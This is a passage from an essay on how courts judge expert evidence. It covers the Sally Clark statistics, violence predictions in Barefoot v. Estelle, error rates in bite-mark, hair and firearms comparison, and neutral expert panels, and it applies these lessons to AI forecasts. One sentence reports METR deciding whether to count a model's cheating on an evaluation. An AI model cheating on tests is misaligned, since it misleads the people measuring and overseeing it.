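Some survey evidence also supports training. Garrett, Gardner and colleagues surveyed 164 judges from 39 states who had attended programmes at the National Judicial College (*Judges and Forensic Science Education*, 2021). Judges with more training in forensic science were more likely to see themselves as gatekeepers and reported excluding a larger share of the forensic evidence that came before them.

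These are the judges' own estimates of what they had done, and judges who have just taken a course on junk science may remember their exclusions best. Judges who were already sceptical may also be more likely to sign up for courses. The bigger problem is that the survey did not check whether the excluded evidence was bad, and the experiments suggest that judges can exclude a great deal without telling good evidence from bad. A February 2025 summary of the survey describes the effect of additional training as unknown. *Judges' Daubert Decisions* (2024), a research review, concludes that we know little about how judges decide which expert evidence to admit.

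Another approach is to give judges less to assess. *Statistical Learning Can Help the Judiciary Fulfill Its Gatekeeping Role* (Baker, 2025) proposes that experts in financial cases let algorithms select a statistical model from the data, which would leave the experts fewer choices that they could slant. This could help, although someone would still have to choose the data.

### Sally Clark and the figure of 1 in 73 million

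In November 1999, a jury at Chester Crown Court in England convicted Sally Clark of murdering her two baby sons. Christopher had died at 11 weeks in 1996, and Harry at eight weeks in 1998. The doctors disagreed about the medical evidence, and at least four of them would have recorded Harry's cause of death as unascertained.

The jury also heard a statistic from Professor Sir Roy Meadow, a paediatrician who testified for the prosecution. It came from a large study of sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS), or cot death, the diagnosis when a baby dies suddenly and nobody can find a cause. In families where nobody smoked, someone earned a wage, and the mother was at least 27 or had no earlier child, the study put the rate of SIDS at 1 in 8,543 births. Meadow multiplied this rate by itself to get the chance of two such deaths in one family, about 1 in 73 million. With some 700,000 births a year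 in Great Britain, he said, this would happen by chance about once in a hundred years. His testimony appears in the 2003 appeal judgment, published by The National Archives.

The chance that two things both happen is the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second *given that the first has happened*. Meadow used 1 in 8,543 for both, which is correct only if the deaths are independent, meaning that one cot death in a family does not change the risk to the next child. *Statement of Professor A. P. Dawid*, a statistician's report for Clark's appeal, called this a very extreme assumption that needed justification. Two brothers share many genes and usually a home, and if something in either makes cot death more likely, the first death is a sign that the second child is at higher risk too. Engineers make the same mistake when they treat two safety systems as independent although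 a single fault could disable both.

Meadow compared the deaths to backing an 80-to-1 outsider in the Grand National and winning four years in a row. That comparison assumes independent events, as when a gambler backs a different horse each year, but the Clark boys had the same parents, so their deaths may not have been independent. The arithmetic was also wrong, since four successive 1-in-80 chances come to about 1 in 41 million, not the 1 in 73 million he had given.

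The mathematician Ray Hill used the study's data to estimate how much a first cot death raises the risk to a sibling. *Plus*, a mathematics magazine, gives his estimate as 10 to 22 times the average risk, which makes the chance of a second death about 1 in 100. The average risk of a first death is 1 in 1,303, so two deaths would occur in about 1 in 130,000 families. *Counsel assisting Part 2 Chapter 6*, from Australia's Folbigg Inquiry into another mother's convictions, gives Hill's estimate as 5 to 10 times. Even at 5 times, two deaths would occur in about 1 in 340,000 families. These figures are for average families. Clark's family was at lower risk, which explains part of the difference from 1 in 73 million.

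The figure of 1 in 8,543 was very uncertain. Dawid did not have the underlying data, but his rough reconstruction suggested that the figure might be based on as few as four deaths and the true rate could be three times higher. That alone would change 1 in 73 million to about 1 in 9 million. The study had also used the same data to select the three risk factors and calculate the rates, which tends to make such figures look more accurate than they are. Dawid thought it would be hard to rule out a figure of 1 in a million.

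### The prosecutor's fallacy

Even if the figure of 1 in 73 million had been correct, it would only have been the chance that a family like the Clarks would lose two babies to SIDS, not the chance that Clark was innocent. The prosecutor's fallacy is to mistake the probability of the evidence if the defendant is innocent for the probability that the defendant is innocent given the evidence. The Royal Statistical Society (2001) pointed out that some newspapers made this mistake when they reported 1 in 73 million as the chance that the deaths were accidental. The Avandia judge made the same kind of error.

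Two babies dying in one family is very rare whatever the cause. Since it had happened, the jury needed to know which explanation was more likely. Dawid showed how to work this out with invented figures. Suppose that 1 in 5 million families like the Clarks lose two babies to SIDS, and 1 in 15 million lose two to murder. Among 150 million such families, 30 would lose two babies to SIDS and 10 to murder. If there are no other possible causes, the chance that a family's two babies were murdered, given that both died, is 10 in 40, or 25%.

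Suppose that doctors would find the medical signs seen in this case in 1 in 20 double murders but only 1 in 100 cases of double SIDS. The signs are then five times as likely under murder, so the odds of murder against SIDS rise from 1:3 to 5:3, which makes the probability of murder 62.5%. Murder is still far from certain, even though double SIDS was a 1-in-5-million event.

Dawid also applied Meadow's method to murder. Of the 649,489 babies born in England and Wales in 1996, 14 were later classed as having been murdered before their first birthday. Squaring that rate gives a chance of about 1 in 2.15 billion that two babies in one family are murdered, so by the same reasoning the jury could have ruled out murder. Dawid did not offer this as a real estimate, because two murders in a family are not independent either.

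Observed figures came later from Care of Next Infant (CONI), a programme that supports parents who have already lost a baby to SIDS. According to Newswise's *Repeated unexpected infant deaths most likely to be from natural causes*, a follow-up study found 18 families with two SIDS deaths and two families with probable double homicides. Those figures depend on investigators having classified each death correctly, and they don't account for the medical evidence in Clark's case. The philosopher Neven Sesardic considers the statisticians' advice problematic at every step, but whatever the right numbers were, 1 in 73 million was not the probability that Clark was innocent.

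### How long the correction took

Professor Berry, an editor of the SIDS study, testified at the trial that the squaring was an illegitimate oversimplification. The study included a warning that its figures left out other factors that might run in families, but the jury saw only a table without that warning. Clark's lawyers cross-examined Meadow on his figures but never asked the judge to exclude them. The judge told the jury that "we do not convict people in these courts on statistics", and in his summing-up he reminded them of Berry's objections.

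Less than eight weeks after the verdict, Stephen Watkins argued in the *British Medical Journal* that the error made the conviction unsafe (*Conviction by mathematical error?*, 2000). Watkins was a director of public health, not a lawyer or a statistician.

The Court of Appeal dismissed Clark's first appeal in October 2000. The judges accepted that the figure did not help in deciding whether the deaths were natural, but they thought the exact number did not matter because the prosecution only needed to show that repeated cot deaths are rare. They found the rest of the evidence overwhelming. The Royal Statistical Society's *Letter from the President to the Lord Chancellor* (2002) replied that the error in the figure was probably very large and almost certainly counted against Clark. It criticized the court for being content with written submissions from the statisticians. It also pointed out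 that the judges had missed an error in Meadow's "once in a hundred years", which combined a risk for low-risk families with the number of births in all families.

The Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, sent the case back to the Court of Appeal in 2002, and the court quashed the convictions in January 2003, more than three years after the trial. It did so mainly because the pathologist who examined Harry had failed to disclose laboratory results showing bacteria in the fluid around his brain and spine, and a medical expert now believed that an infection had probably killed him. The judges heard only brief argument about the statistics, although they said that the issue would probably have been enough by itself to overturn the convictions. An earlier panel had known about the statistical problem and upheld the verdict, so Clark might well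 have stayed in prison without the laboratory results.

### Which checks lay people can perform

Lay people do not reliably spot a missing control group or an untrustworthy test, and pointing out the flaw does not always help. In experiments Kovera describes, a well-informed cross-examination made mock jurors notice a missing control group, but it did not help when a psychological test was unreliable or a study failed to measure what it was supposed to. An opposing expert mostly made jurors doubt both experts, whichever was right. The exception was an expert who used a visual demonstration to show jurors each flaw and how it undermined the conclusion. Some judges appoint a neutral adviser instead.

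Lay people did better in the Clark case when a check needed only ordinary knowledge. During the trial, the jurors asked a very good question, whether there were blood tests for Harry, but the answers, though accurate, did not mention the abnormal laboratory results. In 2003, the appeal judges pointed out that if a second cot death were as unlikely as the 1 in 73 million figure implied, there would be no reason to run the CONI programme. Anyone who knew about the programme could have made that argument at the trial, though the appeal judges also knew what statisticians had written by then.

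There is less evidence about what lay people do well than about what they do badly, and most of it comes from this case and the experiment on police searches. It suggests that officials can ask whether any results are missing, compare a forecast with what they already know, and follow detailed rules. They should not try to combine probabilities in their heads. A forecaster can do that for them in whole numbers, as Dawid did with his 150 million families, and should include the figures for the rival explanation.

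## Violence predictions and bite-mark matches that courts admitted untested

Texas law required some juries to make a forecast themselves. In November 1978, a Bell County jury convicted Thomas Barefoot of murdering a police officer and then had to decide whether he should be executed. The decision depended mainly on whether there was "a probability that the defendant would commit criminal acts of violence" and so remain a threat to society.

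According to the opinions in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983), the jurors heard that Barefoot had four earlier convictions, two for drugs and two for illegally possessing firearms, but none for violence. They also heard that he had escaped from a jail in New Mexico, where he faced charges of statutory rape and unlawfully restraining a child. Witnesses from towns in five states said he had a bad reputation, without giving examples.

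The prosecution also called two psychiatrists, John Holbrook and James Grigson, who had never examined Barefoot or asked to. The prosecutor described a hypothetical man with Barefoot's history and asked what he would do in future. Holbrook, a former chief of psychiatric services for the Texas prisons, said "within reasonable psychiatric certainty" that the man would probably be violent again. Grigson, who said he had examined between 30,000 and 40,000 people, put the chance at "one hundred percent and absolute". Both said their answers would be the same if the man were in prison. The jury deliberated for an hour and gave answers that meant a death sentence.

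### Why the Supreme Court allowed the predictions

The American Psychiatric Association (APA) filed a brief supporting Barefoot when his case reached the Supreme Court. The APA's best estimate was that psychiatrists were wrong in two out of three predictions of long-term violence. It also said that psychiatrists had no special skill in making these predictions.

The Court upheld the sentence by six votes to three. Justice Byron White, writing for the majority, did not dispute the APA's estimate. He pointed out that judges and parole boards routinely predict behaviour, and that Texas jurors had to make this prediction with or without expert help. If untrained jurors could do it, he saw little sense in barring psychiatrists from offering a view. The defence could cross-examine them and call its own experts, and White trusted jurors to sort good testimony from bad.

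Barefoot's lawyer cross-examined both psychiatrists about the studies showing that predictions of violence were unreliable. Holbrook said he knew many of the studies and disagreed with them. Grigson said he did not know most of them, that only a "small minority group" of psychiatrists accepted their conclusions, and that the APA did not. The APA contradicted him in its brief, but long after the jury had decided.

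The defence called no expert at the trial. Texas law provided $500 for investigation and expert testimony when a defendant could not pay. At a later hearing, a psychiatrist testifying for Barefoot said that his hospital would dismiss a doctor who claimed 100% certainty about someone he had not examined. White observed that the defence could have presented similar testimony at the trial.

Justice Harry Blackmun, dissenting, doubted that a defence expert would have helped. He argued that an honest one could say only that nobody can reliably predict future violence, and that jurors who have to make a prediction will be tempted to follow the expert who claims to know. A lower court had found that predictions become much more accurate when someone has a pattern of repeated violence. Blackmun replied that this may be true, but the prosecution had shown no such pattern in Barefoot's past.

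White was right that the jury would have had to make a forecast even without the psychiatrists, but that is a better reason to give jurors statistics on how often people like Barefoot are violent again than to let a doctor claim certainty. The Court was deciding only whether the Constitution prohibited the testimony, which is harder for a defendant to establish than a violation of an ordinary rule of evidence. Texas executed Barefoot in 1984. Ten years after the ruling, Blackmun wrote the *Daubert* opinion, which told federal judges to check an expert's reliability themselves. Perlin (2024), in *Their Futures, So Full of Dread*, calls *Barefoot* the Court's most heavily criticised criminal procedure decision in modern history.

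### What "wrong two times out of three" means

Blackmun quoted a comment that a judgement less accurate than a coin flip could hardly be called expert. The comparison is unfair to the psychiatrists because the APA's estimate covers only the people they predicted would be violent. Suppose 10% of a group will be violent. Someone who flips a coin for each member will flag half the group at random, and only 10% of those flagged will turn out violent. Psychiatrists who were right about a third of the people they flagged would be doing more than three times as well.

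Blackmun had a stronger basis for saying that a person a psychiatrist calls dangerous will probably not be violent. This can be true even of a good test if violence is rare. Suppose that 5% of a group of 1,000 prisoners will commit a serious assault, and that a test gives the right answer for 80% of those who will and 80% of those who won't. It flags 40 of the 50 violent prisoners and 190 of the 950 others. Of the 230 prisoners flagged, 40, or about 17%, will be violent.

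The test still provides information, because a flagged prisoner is more than three times as likely to be violent as the average one. Of the 770 prisoners it clears, only 10, or 1.3%, will be violent. But predicting that nobody will be violent would be correct 95% of the time, compared with 80% for the test. The test would have to be 95% accurate for both violent and nonviolent prisoners before half of those it flagged were violent.

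How high a predicted risk must be to justify an action depends on the action. A 17% chance of a serious assault might be a good reason to move a prisoner to a more secure wing, but it is far too low to justify killing someone to prevent the assault.

### What happened to the prisoners

The psychologist John Edens and his colleagues tested predictions like Grigson's against the prison records of 155 Texas prisoners whom prosecution experts had called a future danger. *Improbable Predictions at Capital Sentencing* (Cunningham and Sorensen, 2010) reports that only 5% committed a serious assault, over prison stays averaging more than ten years. According to the Death Penalty Information Center, none killed again and 31 had no disciplinary record. Edens worked on the study with the Texas Defender Service, a group of defence lawyers that published it as *Deadly Speculation* (2004). The lawyers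 had an interest in the result, but the figures came from the state's own disciplinary records.

Juries seem to do no better than experts at predicting violence. *Probability of Criminal Acts of Violence* (Reidy, Sorensen and Cunningham, 2013) followed 115 men convicted of aggravated murder in Oregon, where juries answer the same question as in Texas. Over an average of about 15 years, 8 of the 78 men whom juries expected to be violent (10.3%) committed an injurious assault or at least three lesser ones, as did 4 of the 37 whom juries did not expect to be violent (10.8%). With groups this small, the study could have missed a modest ability to predict violence, but there is no sign of the ability that the law assumes.

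An older Texas study gives slightly more support to juries' predictions. *Gazing into the Crystal Ball* (Marquart, Ekland-Olson and Sorensen, 1989) covered 126 people who received life sentences for capital murder. Of the 19 whom juries had judged dangerous, 4 were violent in prison (21%), compared with 10 of the 85 whom juries had judged not to be (12%). Because the first group was so small, two more violent prisoners would have raised its rate to 32%, and two fewer would have lowered it to 11%, about the same as the second group's.

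The obvious objection to all these studies is that prison prevents violence. Guards watch high-risk prisoners closely, and a man who never attacks anyone in prison might do so if freed. Prisons have also become much better at controlling violence, and Cunningham and Sorensen note that the murder rate in American state prisons fell by 90% between 1980 and 2002. Texas courts have held that the jury's question covers what a defendant would do in or out of prison, so a prisoner's peaceful behavior there does not prove the jury wrong.

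The conditions on death row do not seem to explain the results. Cunningham, Sorensen and colleagues (2011) followed 111 people who left death row in Texas after courts or officials lifted their death sentences. Of these, 3.6% committed a serious assault while on death row, and 4.5% did after joining the general prison population. In Oregon, the men whom juries had called dangerous were about equally violent whether or not they spent all their time on death row.

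It is much harder to say what the prisoners would have done if released. Marquart and colleagues studied 92 people whom Texas juries had sentenced to death as dangerous but whom the state later spared. One killed a fellow prisoner. Twelve eventually went free, and one of those killed again, but twelve people are too few to estimate a rate. Psychiatric patients provide better evidence. After a 1971 court ruling, Pennsylvania released 586 patients from a maximum-security hospital for the criminally insane, and 14% assaulted someone in the community within four years. These patients differed from convicted murderers in many ways, but their release shows that most people held as dangerous may not attack anyone even when they have the chance.

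The objection also does little to defend Grigson and Holbrook, because they had said that prison would make no difference. In other Texas trials, Grigson testified that defendants would go on killing wherever the state put them. He called Randall Dale Adams dangerous, and Adams spent time on death row for a murder that, Marquart and colleagues report, he is widely acknowledged not to have committed. An appeals court made the opposite error with Noe Beltran, the prisoner who killed in custody. He had left death row because the court found too little evidence that he was dangerous.

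Defence experts have a much better record, but that does not mean they are better at telling which prisoners will be violent. Cunningham and Sorensen checked 73 defendants whom Cunningham, testifying for the defence, had described as unlikely to commit serious violence in prison. None completed a serious assault over an average of 4.4 years. But about 95% of such prisoners commit no serious assault, so anyone who calls every defendant low-risk will look accurate. Cunningham did better because he started from the base rate, which any juror could have used if someone had supplied it.

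### How bite-mark comparison became accepted

In bite-mark comparison, a dentist compares a wound with a mould of a suspect's teeth and gives an opinion on whether those teeth made it. American courts began to rely on it widely after *People v. Marx* (1975), in which a California appeals court considered an unusually deep bite on a dead woman's nose. Three dentists said the defendant's teeth had made the bite, although they accepted that there was no established science of identifying people from bite marks. The court allowed their testimony anyway, partly because jurors could judge the match for themselves from the photographs and models.

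That ruling was defensible for one exceptionally clear wound, but later courts cited it to admit comparisons of much fainter marks, and their rulings in turn became authority for other courts. Koehler (2018), in *How Trial Judges Should Think About Forensic Science Evidence*, writes that trial courts commonly admit bite marks because other courts have done so. A lawyer could eventually cite dozens of decisions in favour of the method, even though none of the judges had seen evidence that it worked.

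Like the followers in Goldman's example, a court that admits a method only because an earlier court admitted it adds no evidence that the method is sound. Precedent is valuable in law because it lets people know the rules in advance. But whether a dentist can identify a biter from a bite mark is a question of fact, and if one court gets it wrong, the courts that follow it repeat the mistake.

In 2009, a National Academy of Sciences committee found that researchers had done little rigorous work to test the basic premises of many forensic methods, including bite-mark matching, hair comparison and firearms analysis. It called the courts "utterly ineffective" at making practitioners test these methods.

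The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of leading scientists and engineers, went further in 2016 by setting out what evidence a forensic method needs. For methods that depend on an examiner's judgement of whether two marks look alike, PCAST held that the only way to validate them is to test examiners on samples whose source is known. It found few such studies of bite marks, and in those, examiners matched marks to the wrong person so often that PCAST called the method "clearly scientifically unreliable at present".

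Prosecutors and forensic scientists objected strongly. The National District Attorneys Association said that PCAST had ignored a large body of research, and the FBI said much the same. Forensic organisations complained that PCAST included no practising examiners. The prosecutors also argued that their methods were partly technical skills and should not have to meet a scientific standard. The complaint about ignored research would be a good one if that research tested how often examiners are right, and anyone could settle it by producing the studies. The argument about technical skill is weaker, because the Supreme Court had already ruled in *Kumho Tire* that judges must screen technical experts as well as scientific ones.

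### Hair comparison and the examiner who was never wrong

For decades, FBI examiners compared hairs from crime scenes with suspects' hairs under a microscope. In 2015, the FBI announced the first results of a review of old trial transcripts, conducted with the Justice Department and two defence organisations. Examiners had given testimony that helped the prosecution in 268 trials, and in 257 of them (96%) the reviewers found statements that the science could not support. Some examiners had said that a hair came from one particular person. Others had cited the number of hairs they had compared during their careers as though it measured their accuracy, much as Grigson had cited his tens of thousands of patients.

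The reviewers behind the 96% figure checked what examiners had claimed in court. An examiner could overstate a correct match, so the figure doesn't measure how often examiners matched the wrong hairs. The FBI's own scientists provided better evidence on accuracy in 2002, when they ran DNA tests on 80 pairs of hairs that examiners had found to be similar. In 9 of the pairs, or about 11%, the hairs came from different people. The examiners could not have learned this from experience, because before DNA testing nobody could tell them when they were wrong.

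Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, faced the same problem in 2008. *Up to the courts* (Skene, 2018) retells his account of a firearms examiner who proposed to testify that shell casings from a crime scene matched a gun found under the defendant's bed. Rakoff asked for the method's error rate, and the examiner said it was zero. Asked how that was possible, the examiner replied that in every case in which he had testified, the defendant had been convicted.

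A conviction cannot show that the examiner was right, because his testimony helped to produce it. If he had matched the wrong gun and the jury had believed him, he would have counted the mistake as a success. Rakoff found this out by asking how the examiner knew he was right, a question that required no knowledge of firearms.

In a proper test, researchers fire cartridges from guns they have chosen, give examiners pairs of casings without revealing which came from the same gun, and count the wrong answers. The samples should be as difficult as those in real cases. Ideally, examiners should not know they are being tested, since people may take more care when they do. They should also know nothing about the crime, because hearing that the suspect has confessed may influence what they see. Skene reports that a few laboratories have included test samples in ordinary work without telling examiners,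 with promising results, but that this is hard to arrange where examiners routinely talk to investigators.

Jurors assume this sort of testing has already happened. Koehler asked 322 people eligible for jury service about three false statements on forensic science, including that decades of scientific tests provide reliable accuracy figures for most methods used in court. Nearly two-thirds believed all three. In another survey he describes, the public's median estimates of an examiner's chance of error ranged from one in 100,000 to one in 10 million, depending on the method.

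### How to count "inconclusive"

PCAST found only one well-designed study of firearms examiners, and took from it an error rate of 1 in 66, which might be as high as 1 in 46. That is much lower than the rate for bite marks but still well above zero, and it depends on how the results are counted.

The examiners in that study made 2,178 comparisons of casings that came from different guns. They wrongly declared a match in 22, correctly ruled one out in 1,421, and called the other 735 inconclusive. PCAST left out the inconclusive answers and divided 22 by the remaining 1,443, which gives an error rate of 1.5%, or 1 in 66. Including the inconclusive answers in the total lowers the rate to 1.0% if they don't count as mistakes and raises it to 35% if they do.

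| How inconclusive answers count | Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 22 / 1,443 | 1.5% |
| Not as mistakes | 22 / 2,178 | 1.0% |
| As mistakes | 757 / 2,178 | 35% |

No single way of counting "inconclusive" answers is right for every purpose. An examiner who cannot tell should say so, and calling this an error seems harsh. But an innocent defendant would want the examiner to rule out the gun, and in a third of these comparisons the examiner did not. Examiners could also answer "inconclusive" on every hard pair in a test and then declare matches on equally hard pairs in real cases, so the test would overstate their accuracy. A juror who has heard an examiner declare a match most needs to know how often such declarations are wrong, which also depends on how often the guns police submit are the right ones.

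A lay reader can deal with all this by asking for the raw counts. Choosing what to count is like METR's decision about whether to count cheating when it measured GPT-5.6 Sol, and it can change the result as much.

### Developments since 2016

The scientific case against bite-mark matching has grown stronger. In 2023, a review by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's measurement laboratory, found no adequate support for the assumptions that the biting edges of people's front teeth are unique, that skin records their pattern accurately, or that examiners can interpret the marks reliably.

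In 2017, the American Association for the Advancement of Science agreed with PCAST that studies support fingerprint comparison, although examiners make more mistakes than people had assumed. In June 2023, Maryland's highest court ruled 4–3 that a firearms examiner should not have told a jury, without qualification, that bullets came from the defendant's gun. Examiners in Maryland can still say whether marks on a bullet are consistent with a particular gun.

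The notes to the December 2023 amendment of Rule 702 tell forensic experts to avoid claiming 100% certainty when their method is subjective, and say that judges should get an estimate of the error rate where possible. As of 2026, the amended rule applies in federal courts, but states prosecute most violent crimes under their own rules of evidence. The Justice Department let its National Commission on Forensic Science, one source of pressure for reform, expire in 2017.

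### Why criminal courts screened experts less

Money explains part of the difference from civil cases like *Daubert*. Merrell Dow could pay specialists to go through every study of Bendectin, whereas a defendant with $500 for investigation and experts could hardly commission research on bite marks. Without tests, defence lawyers also had no measured error rate to bring up in cross-examination, and had to rely on the examiner's word.

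In the Bendectin litigation, the plaintiffs were asking a court to accept a claim that the published research contradicted. A prosecutor who offers a bite-mark match, by contrast, can cite decades of rulings, and the defence has to persuade a judge that all those earlier courts were wrong. Many judges will be reluctant to conclude that when people have already gone to prison because of the method.

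Another explanation is that the government usually offers this evidence. Police laboratories produce it routinely, and a ruling against one method could weaken many prosecutions at once. Risinger's figures on criminal defendants' failed challenges fit this explanation. Koehler adds that as long as judges kept admitting the evidence, forensic scientists had little reason to improve their methods or run tests that might embarrass them.

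The courts' decisions are more defensible than their critics sometimes allow. Trials have to end, so judges cannot wait for the ideal study. Skene points out that scientific support builds gradually, so there is no clear moment at which a method becomes valid. A judge can also admit a method but limit what experts can claim from it, for instance by letting an examiner describe similarities between two casings but not say how likely it is that they came from different guns. In *Daubert*, the Supreme Court named cross-examination and opposing evidence as the proper way to attack evidence that is "shaky but admissible".

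This defence works fairly well for firearms. An examiner who wrongly declares a match about once in 66 definite answers can give a jury useful evidence, provided the jury hears that error rate. The defence works badly for bite marks, because existing tests suggest the method fails. Limiting what examiners claim may not help much, because jurors who hear that two marks look similar are likely to infer a match themselves.

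### Credentials, long use and AI forecasts

Grigson had a distinguished career, and many courts had accepted bite-mark matches, but neither fact showed how often the predictions or matches were right. An AI forecaster's distinguished career, widely used model and citations by many governments don't show how often the forecasts are right either. When a ministry supports a forecast by noting that another ministry relies on it, officials should trace the citations back to see whether any of them leads to a test.

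Regulators need a test that compares the method's results with known outcomes. For a forecast of what AI will be able to do in a year, the forecaster can list every earlier forecast made with the same method and say which came true. The list has to include forecasts that were too vague to score, since these are equivalent to "inconclusive" findings in forensics. It should also show what share of the forecaster's warnings came true, because someone who predicts trouble every year will eventually be right.

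Officials should also check whether anyone would have noticed a mistake. A developer might say that its safety test has never missed a dangerous model because no model that passed has caused a disaster. But if few models are dangerous, or if dangerous ones rarely get the chance to do harm, a useless test could have the same record. Better evidence would come from deliberately giving some models a dangerous ability and seeing whether testers can find those models without being told which they are.

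Nobody can check forecasts of catastrophe in these ways, so the forecaster should say that the error rate is unknown. Officials may still have to act on them. Blackmun quoted the APA's advice that psychiatrists whose patients might be violent should monitor them closely, follow up often and be willing to change the decision. He noted that none of this is possible after an execution. A regulator acting on an untested forecast can often follow that advice, for example by requiring a developer to run further tests and setting a date to review the results.

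## Breast implants, neutral expert panels and the judges' science manual

A judge who trusts neither side's experts can appoint a neutral one. Federal judges rarely do this, but two did in the 1990s, when thousands of women were suing the makers of silicone breast implants and the parties' experts disagreed about whether the implants caused disease.

By 1988 an estimated one million women had undergone breast enlargement surgery, according to *Halo and spillover effect illustrations for selected beneficial medical devices and drugs*. In 1982 doctors described three Australian women with implants who had connective-tissue disease, a group of illnesses that includes lupus, in which the immune system attacks the body's own tissues. The first multi-million-dollar lawsuit over such illnesses began in California that year.

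Three cases justified research but proved very little. Among a million women with implants, some would develop lupus anyway, and only a comparison with similar women without implants can show whether implants add to the number. Nobody had published a good comparison when a San Francisco jury awarded one woman about $1.7 million in 1984, or when another jury awarded $7.3 million in 1991.

Both juries also found that the manufacturer, Dow Corning, had committed fraud, so they were deciding more than a scientific question. Marcia Angell, an editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, told Epi Monitor in 1997 that lawyers treat the question of cause as a minor step and may care more about proving malice or a failure to warn.

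In 1992 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took most silicone breast implants off the market because the manufacturers had not shown them to be safe. That was a sensible ground for a regulator, but many people took the decision as proof of harm, and the lawsuits multiplied. In 1994 the manufacturers agreed to pay about $4.25 billion to settle them. That June, researchers at the Mayo Clinic reported about the same rate of connective-tissue disease among 749 women with implants as among other local women. The study was too small to rule out even a near tripling of the risk, but it was much better evidence than the juries had seen. More women then claimed under the settlement than the money could cover, and Dow Corning filed for bankruptcy in 1995.

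### Two ways to borrow expertise

In 1996 Judge Robert Jones, in Oregon, had to decide whether the plaintiffs' experts met the Daubert test. He appointed four technical advisers with expertise in epidemiology, rheumatology, immunology and toxicology, and polymer chemistry. They attended hearings with the parties' experts, then reported to him on whether the experts' methods were sound. That December he excluded testimony that breast implants cause disease throughout the body, but he delayed the effect of his ruling until a second, national panel had reported.

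Judge Sam Pointer, who was managing the federal implant cases together in Alabama, ordered that panel on 30 May 1996 to advise on the claims of women who had opted out of the settlement, according to The Gray Sheet's *Global Breast Implant Settlement Science Panel Will Provide Opinions in Opt-Out Cases*. A separate selection panel proposed candidates, so the parties did not choose the experts. Pointer then appointed an epidemiologist, an immunologist, a rheumatologist and a toxicologist.

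He asked them whether existing research gave a reliable basis for concluding that implants cause or worsen disease. He also asked whether a scientist could legitimately hold the opposite view. The second question matters because a judge deciding admissibility does not need to know which expert is right, and a minority view can be respectable enough for a jury to hear.

The panel heard evidence before Pointer for three days in July 1997 (Business Insurance, *Judge Convenes Medical Panel to Assess Breast Implant Claims*, 1997). The parties could still call their own experts at trial, but judges could use the panel's reports in deciding whether to admit those experts' testimony. A Dow Corning spokesman told Business Insurance that the company was "all for it", but the company was also confident the panel would find too little evidence against implants, and parties find it easier to welcome a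 neutral expert when they expect to win.

The panel reported around the start of December 1998, two and a half years after Pointer's order. It found no reliable evidence that implants cause connective-tissue disease, although, according to California Healthline's *Silicone Implants*, the panel did not rule out that later studies would find a link. By then Dow Corning had agreed to pay a further $3.2 billion in its bankruptcy.

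Plaintiffs' lawyers objected that one of the four scientists had dealings with a defendant, Bristol-Myers Squibb, while serving on the panel. Pointer let the report stand, but even a careful selection process had produced an adviser whom one side did not accept as independent.

In 1999 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, then part of the National Academies, also found insufficient evidence that implants cause connective-tissue or rheumatic disease, or any new syndrome, according to *Breast Implant-Associated Immunological Disorders*. The committee was more concerned about local problems such as ruptures and hardened scar tissue. The two groups agreed on the main question, but they had read largely the same studies, so by Goldman's reasoning the second report is worth less than a fully independent confirmation. The report is good evidence that the panel had not misread the research,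 but it could not correct a flaw in the research itself.

Some doctors still dispute the conclusion. The panel's epidemiologist and two colleagues published a pooled analysis of the studies in 2000. *Two hundreds cases of ASIA syndrome following silicone implants* objects that the analysis left out a study that included 10,830 women with implants because the women had reported their own illnesses. The critics write that including it would have given a statistically significant relative risk of 1.3, meaning 30% more disease among women with implants.

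There was good reason to exclude it, because women who had followed the news about implants might have been more likely to report that they were ill. But if the critics are right, the formula from the Bendectin litigation puts the chance that an implant caused a particular woman's disease at 0.3/1.3, or 23%. That is too low to win in court on statistics alone but could still justify action by a regulator. The FDA allowed silicone implants back on the market in 2006, and some women continue to report fatigue, fever and joint pain that they attribute to the implants.

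### How a court appoints its own expert, and why few do

Under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, either party can ask for a neutral expert, or the judge can propose one. The judge first gives the parties a chance to object and may ask them for names. The judge can then appoint someone the parties agree on or someone else, as long as that person consents. The judge must explain the expert's duties in writing or at a conference the parties can attend.

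A court-appointed expert reports any findings to both sides. Either side can then question the expert under oath before trial, call them as a witness and cross-examine them. The judge may tell the jury that the court appointed the expert. In most civil cases the parties pay the fee, in shares the judge sets. Technical advisers like those in Oregon work under a judge's general powers instead, and usually advise the judge without testifying.

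*Court-Appointed Expert Panels* (Reisinger, 1998) identifies two problems that appointing such panels might solve: the parties may hire experts who will say what they are paid to say, and the judge may not understand the science well enough to act as gatekeeper. Both problems are common, but judges rarely appoint their own experts. Joe Cecil studied the practice for the Federal Judicial Center, the research and education arm of the federal courts. He said in CancerNetwork's *Judges Urged to Appoint Their Own Expert Witnesses* that in 1990 he and his colleagues found more articles calling for court-appointed experts than actual examples. When he and Thomas Willging surveyed federal trial judges soon afterwards, 86 of the 431 who replied had ever appointed an expert, about half of them only once.

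Money is one reason. An injured person may be unable to pay half the fee, and if the company pays all of it, the expert may no longer look neutral. Judges also tend not to realize they need help until late in a case, when finding and briefing an expert would delay the trial.

Lawyers dislike losing control over expert testimony. They choose their own witnesses and know roughly what those witnesses will say, but a neutral expert may destroy a case that took years to prepare. Many judges are also uneasy about neutral experts, because American courts expect the parties to produce the evidence.

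The most serious worry is that the neutral expert will in effect decide the case. Jurors who hear that the judge chose one of three experts will probably believe that one. Judges told Cecil and Willging that outcomes had almost always matched the appointed expert's advice. This could mean that the experts were right, or that nobody felt able to disagree with them. Pointer reduced the danger, though he could not remove it, by appointing experts from four fields and asking them about legitimate disagreement.

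*Neutral Science Panels* (Hooper, Cecil and Willging, 2001) calls the two implant panels a marked departure from the usual way of presenting testimony. The effort made sense because thousands of lawsuits raised the same scientific question. A question that many agencies face about the same AI models might also justify a panel that takes two and a half years, though a single car accident would not.

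A panel also depends on others' research. In *Expert Games in Silicone Gel Breast Implant Litigation*, Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and law, doubts that appointing experts is a general solution, because it ignores the circumstances in which people produce scientific evidence. By 1998 Pointer's panel had many studies to read, much of that work prompted by the controversy, whereas an equally good panel in 1991 would have had to report that the answer was unknown.

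### The judges' science manual

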